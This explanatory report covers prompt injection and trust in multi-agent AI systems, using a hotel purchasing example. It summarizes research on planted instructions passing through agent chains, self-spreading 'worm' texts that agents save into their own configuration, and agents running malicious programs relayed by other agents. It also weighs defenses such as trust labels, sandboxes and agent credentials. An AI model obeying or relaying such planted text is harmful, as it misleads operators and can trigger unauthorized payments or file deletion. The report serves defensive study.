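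An agent can also require several sources to agree before it repeats a claim. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a lie onto any one site. If the agent checks three sites and needs all of them to agree, and the attacker's chances are independent, the lie gets through only 0.1% of the time. But if all three sites copy their reviews from the same supplier, the attacker needs to fool only the supplier, and the chance is back to 10%.

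Honest sources can share errors too. Suppose *n* sites each estimate a vacuum cleaner's battery life, their errors are about the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With ten sites and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.8. Adding more sites helps less and less, and even a million of them would be worth no more than two independent ones.

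Counting the domains that repeat a claim is a poor way to tell how many independent sources support it. Khodayari and colleagues found one template, containing an instruction for AI systems to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, on 1,018 hosts. The near-identical wording suggests that a single person or program placed all the copies. If the text had been a false claim about a vacuum cleaner, an agent that counted hosts would have counted more than a thousand independent sources for it. Software can count pages that share wording, owners or web servers as one source, but an attacker can have a language model reword each copy and pay for separate domains.

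A few sources with a known connection to the subject are more useful than many unknown ones. In Zscaler's second test, two of the 26 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the imitation DeBank site legitimate. When the researchers also supplied the real site for comparison, no model made that mistake. A short list of reference sites could therefore help an agent that is free to read everything else. The operator would have to know the right site in advance, which is easy for a well-known company but not for the only workshop that repairs an obscure vacuum cleaner.

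Requiring sources to agree also holds back true claims that are new. When the first owner reports a battery fire, there are no other reports to confirm it, so an agent that waits for three independent reports will stay silent when the warning matters most. It would do better to pass on the report and name its source.

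## Does source trust survive when agents read each other's outputs?

When an agent reports a battery fire and names its source, the reader can weigh the claim. That reader may be another agent that passes its own version on to a third. Each agent's output mixes its own reasoning with whatever it has read, so a valid signature from a trusted agent may cover text from an unknown source. Like a car with a valid certificate and a faulty sensor, the agent can be correctly identified and still send false information.

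### From a Reddit comment to an order

Suppose a hotel uses three agents to replace its vacuum cleaners. A research agent reads the web, a planning agent decides what to buy, and a purchasing agent places the order. Each signs its messages with its own key. A stranger on Reddit has falsely claimed that the hotel's usual machine overheats and added a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain shop for replacements.

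1. The research agent opens the thread. Its software confirms that the page came from Reddit and arrived intact.
2. The agent writes a summary saying that owners report overheating and that the shop is the recommended supplier. It signs the summary.
3. The planning agent verifies the signature, accepts the summary as a colleague's work, and writes and signs a plan to buy twelve machines from the shop.
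4. The purchasing agent verifies that signature too, and asks the payment system to pay.

| Message | What the identity check shows | What the integrity label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit page | It came from Reddit | Untrusted |
| Summary | The hotel's research agent wrote it | Untrusted, because it draws on the page |
| Plan | The hotel's planning agent wrote it | Untrusted, because it draws on the summary |
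| Payment request | The hotel's purchasing agent sent it, and it may place orders | Untrusted, because it draws on the plan |

All four identity checks are correct, and they become more reassuring the further the text gets from the stranger. Authenticated context would accurately record every step but wouldn't stop any of them. The text's label stays the same throughout, so the payment system can refuse to pay a supplier whose name came from untrusted text.

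Reputation scores can also hide that content came from a less trusted source. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants instructions in a low-scoring agent's output. A high-scoring agent then uses that output in its own analysis, and users see only the high score.

Models may also obey another agent more readily than a document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program. Of these, 17 did so at least once when the request came directly from a user, and 15 did when it was hidden in a document. All 18 did when one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent that could run programs.

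The test counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, so it doesn't show how often each model complied. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's requests, which makes its compliance less surprising, but many real systems divide work this way. The second agent also never saw the document that would have made the request look suspicious.

### Twenty agents and one bad text

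If 20 agents contribute to a report, and each independently has a 1% chance of passing on corrupted text, the chance that none of them does is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

Nearly one report in five would therefore contain corrupted text. With 100 agents, only 37% of reports would be clean.

Agents that run the same model are unlikely to fail independently, because wording that misleads one will often mislead the others. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that when attackers in a group chat tried to make agents reveal a secret, prompts that worked well on one agent were also likely to work on others. Agents that run different models may still repeat the same false claim because they read the same Reddit thread. Models with a common ancestor may also share traits that passed unnoticed through training data.

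The table compares three cases. In all of them, each agent fails on 1% of texts.

| How the failures are related | Chance that none of 20 agents fails | Chance that three reviewers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One text in 50 misleads each agent half the time, and the others mislead none | 98% | 1 in 400 |
| All agents fail on the same texts | 99% | 1 in 100 |

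Correlation between agents' failures makes clean reports more common, because the failures are concentrated in fewer reports. But when one agent fails, many others probably fail too, so a second opinion is worth much less. An operator who asks three copies of a model to check a summary may believe the risk is one in a million when it is closer to one in a hundred.

Attackers can also target the reviewer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an attack in which one planted instruction makes a security agent give bad advice and another makes an audit agent approve it. Both agents would pass an identity check.

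### Instructions that spread

In most prompt injection attacks, the planted text has to mislead only one agent. Researchers have also tested text that makes an agent pass it on to other agents, as a computer worm copies itself between machines.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) first tested this with six agents working on a shared programming project. They gave one agent a belief and an urge to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. At the end, a language model read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected if its file clearly promoted the belief. Harmless beliefs, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread fairly easily. A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of belief spread much less when the first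 agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

The second experiment used a chain of agents. After each pair talked, the software erased their conversation and the newly infected agent met a fresh one, so an instruction could survive only if an agent saved it to a file. The researchers used a language model to improve their texts over many rounds and got agents to pass on instructions ranging from creating an advertisement to deleting files.

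Some agents saved the text in a file that the software loaded into their standing instructions at every start, and these infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere often never mentioned it, so they infected the next agent only 17% of the time. If each meeting has probability *p* of passing on the infection, the number of infected agents tends to grow once each of them meets more than 1/*p* others, which at 55% means two or more.

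A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. The researchers could not find a text that overcame the warning. They also failed to start a purely text-based outbreak on an imitation social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, had more success attacking OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. They tested five models with three ways of reaching the next agent and three harmful actions, running each combination 50 times for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the attack text to its configuration, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then passed the text on during ordinary conversation. The attack succeeded in 63% of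 trials overall, with rates from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

| Route to the next agent | Success across five models | Average length of chain, up to five hops |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Add-on package | 82% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 3.0 |

The chain lengths are for MiniMax M2.5, the model that complied most often. Chains of direct messages were shorter because each agent reworded the text, which gradually made it vaguer and less persuasive. A web page or package stayed the same at every hop.

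Warnings worked less well here. The strictest warning, which told agents never to change their own files on a stranger's instructions, reduced the attack success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. One likely reason is that the warning and the planted text ended up in the same file, and the models often followed whichever gave more specific steps. The warning in *Mind Viruses* also described self-spreading text directly, which may have made it more effective. Operators can't assume that a warning that works in one system will work in another.

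Restricting which commands agents could run stopped all the harmful actions, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. Running the tools in a *sandbox*, a sealed environment that the software discards afterwards, stopped the text from spreading at all, because changes to the configuration never reached the real file.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also estimated how infection would spread through a network of 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. Even with the most resistant model, about 95% of agents would end up infected if operators cleaned only 5% of infected agents per cycle. The estimate assumes that every agent contacted is as easy to persuade as those in the laboratory. The researchers expect a real outbreak to be slower, since people may notice strange messages and busy channels dilute them.

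The results also depend heavily on the model, but more capable models aren't always safer. GPT-5.4 rejected the belief in AI dominance but was about as likely as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on instructions for an action. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers planted the text in its standing instructions. Newer models that better resist ordinary prompt injection would probably also pass on fewer of these texts.

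### What has happened outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that self-spreading text has reached many real agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. They found several attempts to start such text spreading, but no sign that any had been very successful. An attacker there has little need for a worm, because any post can reach any agent and a program can flood the site with posts.

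An attack also doesn't need to spread between agents that share a computer, since misleading one of them may be enough to take over the machine. Spreading is more useful to an attacker when only a few agents read outside text and another, deeper inside a company, has permission to make payments. The hotel's agents are a small example of this arrangement.

Attackers have already exploited the packages that agents install. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc placed more than 1,000 malicious packages on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. The packages posed as useful tools and did not need to spread from agent to agent. But packages were the most effective route in the *AgentWorm* tests, so a worm would have a channel that criminals already use.

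Zhang, Wei and colleagues also examined OpenClaw configuration files that owners had published on GitHub. Of 82 readable files, 51 required callers to authenticate, three restricted commands, and none turned on the sandbox. People who publish their configuration may be unusual, and only 14 of the files came from active deployments. But the most common precaution was authentication, which does not stop hostile text that arrives through an authorised conversation.

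### When everything becomes untrusted

An operator who labels every message can have the opposite problem. Under the usual rule, an output gets the lowest trust level among its inputs, so more and more messages get low trust levels as agents read each other's work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this *label creep*.

Suppose 5% of the documents that agents read are untrusted, and ten research agents each read ten different documents. About 40% of their summaries will be untrusted (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A planning agent that reads three summaries draws on 30 documents, so its plan has a 79% chance of being untrusted. If a manager agent then reads three such plans, based on 90 different documents, the chance is 99%. The label then hardly distinguishes one output from another, so an operator can't block all untrusted requests without stopping nearly all work, or approve them all without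 making the labels useless.

Secrecy labels add to the problem. Zou and colleagues describe a session that contains a user's harmless preference, a private email and an excerpt from a public web page. If everything saved from the session gets the strictest secrecy label and the lowest trust label found in it, the preference is marked both secret and untrusted, and the agent may not be able to use it again.

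Paraphrased text should keep its source label, because planted text can affect a decision even when none of its words appear in the output. Cai and Wen (2026) therefore argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that labels must carry over to reworded text, to decisions the text influenced, and to anything an agent saves for a later session. Their system does this by auditing records afterwards, so it can help investigators trace a bad purchase but doesn't prevent one.

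### Labelling each item separately

Zou and colleagues' design, AgentKernel, labels each saved item instead of the whole session. It divides the conversation into segments from known sources, works out which segments support an item, and labels the item based only on those. The user's preference would then keep its original label even if the agent had also read a web page.

This assumes that software can tell which segments an item depends on. Zou and colleagues admit that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between segments, which may give an item too high a label. Labelling the whole session avoids that mistake but makes far more of the agent's memory unusable. The researchers accept the risk because a separate layer of software still limits what the agent can do.

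### Answers in fixed formats

A research agent could be limited to returning the name of one of five approved machines and its battery life in minutes. The message could not include the stranger's shop, because the format has no field for it. The planning agent could then treat the answer as an ordinary choice.

This assumes that every permitted answer is acceptable, even if an attacker picks it. The false claim about overheating could still change which machine the research agent names. Qu and colleagues use the term *judgment integrity* for resistance to this kind of influence. If *q* is the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read and *J* its decision, then adding irrelevant text *δ* should change nothing:

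*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Empty praise inserted into a scientific paper, for example, shouldn't improve an agent's review of it. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL fully controls instructions and data flow but does not protect judgment. The definition is also hard to apply to a false claim about overheating, because a careful reader with no other evidence might reasonably believe it.

A format limits how much information each answer can carry, but not the number of answers. If the planning agent asks 100 yes-or-no questions, the replies can carry 100 bits, enough to encode about a dozen characters. The operator therefore has to limit the total information passed during the whole exchange.

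### Review before raising a label

An operator can also allow a trust label to rise after a review, provided the misled agent is not the reviewer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, everything it writes stays untrusted until a procedure outside the model clears it.

The decision to raise a label also needs protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, raising a label has no effect if untrusted text influenced the decision. If a Reddit comment leads the agent to run the approval step, the comment's label therefore stays the same. *APPA* (2026) lets software assign labels to data from unlabelled tools, but only up to a ceiling the operator sets in advance. Its guarantee assumes that the software never gives data a higher label than it should.

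These rules control who may raise a label and when, but a detector or a person still has to judge the text. Using a detector means returning to content inspection, which has the same weakness against adaptive attackers. A person may do better but has limited time. If the hotel's agents exchange 500 messages a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours a day. In one report that Zhang, Wei and colleagues found, an OpenClaw user had weakened the approval settings because approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

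Reviewing the order would take less work than reviewing every message that led to it. The hotel's manager could see the supplier, the price and the sources behind the recommendation on one screen. For stricter control, Rajagopalan and Rao let a tool refuse to run unless the agent's signed record includes proof that an earlier check took place. That proof doesn't show whether the reviewer made the right decision.

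### Isolated subagents

Another remedy is to delegate reading untrusted content to a *subagent*, a temporary agent with no access to the main agent's files or tools. *APPA* keeps a separate label for each line of work, so a subagent can read Reddit without lowering the label on unrelated tasks. *AgentWorm*'s sandbox results show that isolation can also stop an infection from surviving a restart.

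Isolation works only if nothing leaves the subagent except its answer. Planted text could also escape through a shared memory, folder or conversation log. The answer remains untrusted, so the operator still needs to restrict it to a fixed format, review it or limit what it can cause.

A small experiment in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) shows why it matters whether agents have separate inputs. It placed three robot agents one after another in a single prompt. An attack on the first agent affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while an attack on the last affected neither in any of five runs. The experiment didn't test an attack on the middle agent. If the result holds more widely, an agent that reads untrusted text should at least come last when it can't have a separate prompt.

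Operators can also check every message between agents. Syed and colleagues combined such checks with a shared record of sources. This reduced "trust leakage", their measure of how much untrusted material influences the final output, from 0.24 to 0.07. They describe the test too briefly to show how well the result would apply to other systems.

### Credentials for agents

Several projects now give agents a form of identification. In A2A, an open standard for communication between agents, each agent publishes a card describing its abilities, which the publisher can sign. According to Zou and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit gives agents cryptographic identities that can work across organisations, and OpenFang uses signed descriptions of its agents.

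In Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel, a central registry signs an identity card that names the agent's developer, code, operator and place of deployment. A trusted program on the agent's computer, called the kernel, holds the private key and signs on the agent's behalf, so a misled agent can't give the key away.

When two agents meet, their kernels verify both cards and issue a temporary pass that allows only what both agents are permitted to do. An agent can create helper agents but can't give them permissions it lacks. If the registry revokes an agent's card, its helpers' cards stop working too. These rules limit the damage one agent can do, whatever it has read.

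AgentKernel also gives content from a verified agent a higher starting level of trust than content from an unknown source. This reduces the work of filtering, but it could recreate the problem in the hotel example. The research agent has a valid card, so its summary could start at a higher trust level than the Reddit page it summarizes. To prevent this, the receiving software should give the message the sender's trust level or that of the message's sources, whichever is lower.

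AgentKernel already records the sources of saved items, so it has much of the information this rule needs. But an agent from another company may not supply a full record, and the receiver would then have to either treat its message as untrusted or trust it without that record. Zou and colleagues base their argument on the design and report no experiments, so it isn't known how often the higher starting level would let hostile text through.

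### What would a certificate for an agent certify?

A key's owner is the easiest property to certify. Software can check which company owns a key with little computation, as it does for websites, but this is weak evidence of whether the agent passes on hostile text. A registry could also certify which code an agent runs. However, in the *AgentWorm* attack, the program stayed the same while its configuration changed. A certificate that covered the configuration would reveal the change, but it would need renewal after every legitimate edit. A certificate that covered the agent's memory might expire after every task.

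Buyers would most like to know how well an agent resists planted instructions. A testing laboratory could measure this, but the result would apply only to the combination of model, instructions and tools it tested, and only to the attacks it used. Suppliers can change a model without any change to the agent's code, so the laboratory would have to repeat its tests, and somebody would have to pay for them. Developers might then choose the most lenient laboratory, as phishers could choose the most lenient certificate authority.

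The registry also becomes a target. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole its signing key could forge a card for any agent. They suggest linking several registries, which would spread the risk but require each registry to decide which of the others to trust.

Revocation is harder for agents than for cars because agents are so easy to copy. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and give each its own key. If the registry revokes one, the operator can start another. Blocking a version of the code by its hash doesn't help much, because changing one character produces a new hash. AgentKernel can revoke an agent's helpers automatically, but not copies that the operator registered separately.

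The registry could revoke the developer or operator instead, but a criminal could register a new company. Revoking a company would also shut down every other agent it runs, including those that have done nothing wrong. If the fault lay in a model that thousands of companies used, revoking all their agents could cause more disruption than the fault.

If each compromised agent misleads two others every ten minutes, one compromised agent becomes 3⁶ = 729 within an hour. Cards that expire after an hour would limit how long a known bad agent could keep sending messages, but only if someone notices the problem and the registry stops renewing that agent's card. The other 728 agents would still have valid cards. Operators would also need source records to find and remove any of the revoked agent's summaries that other agents had saved.
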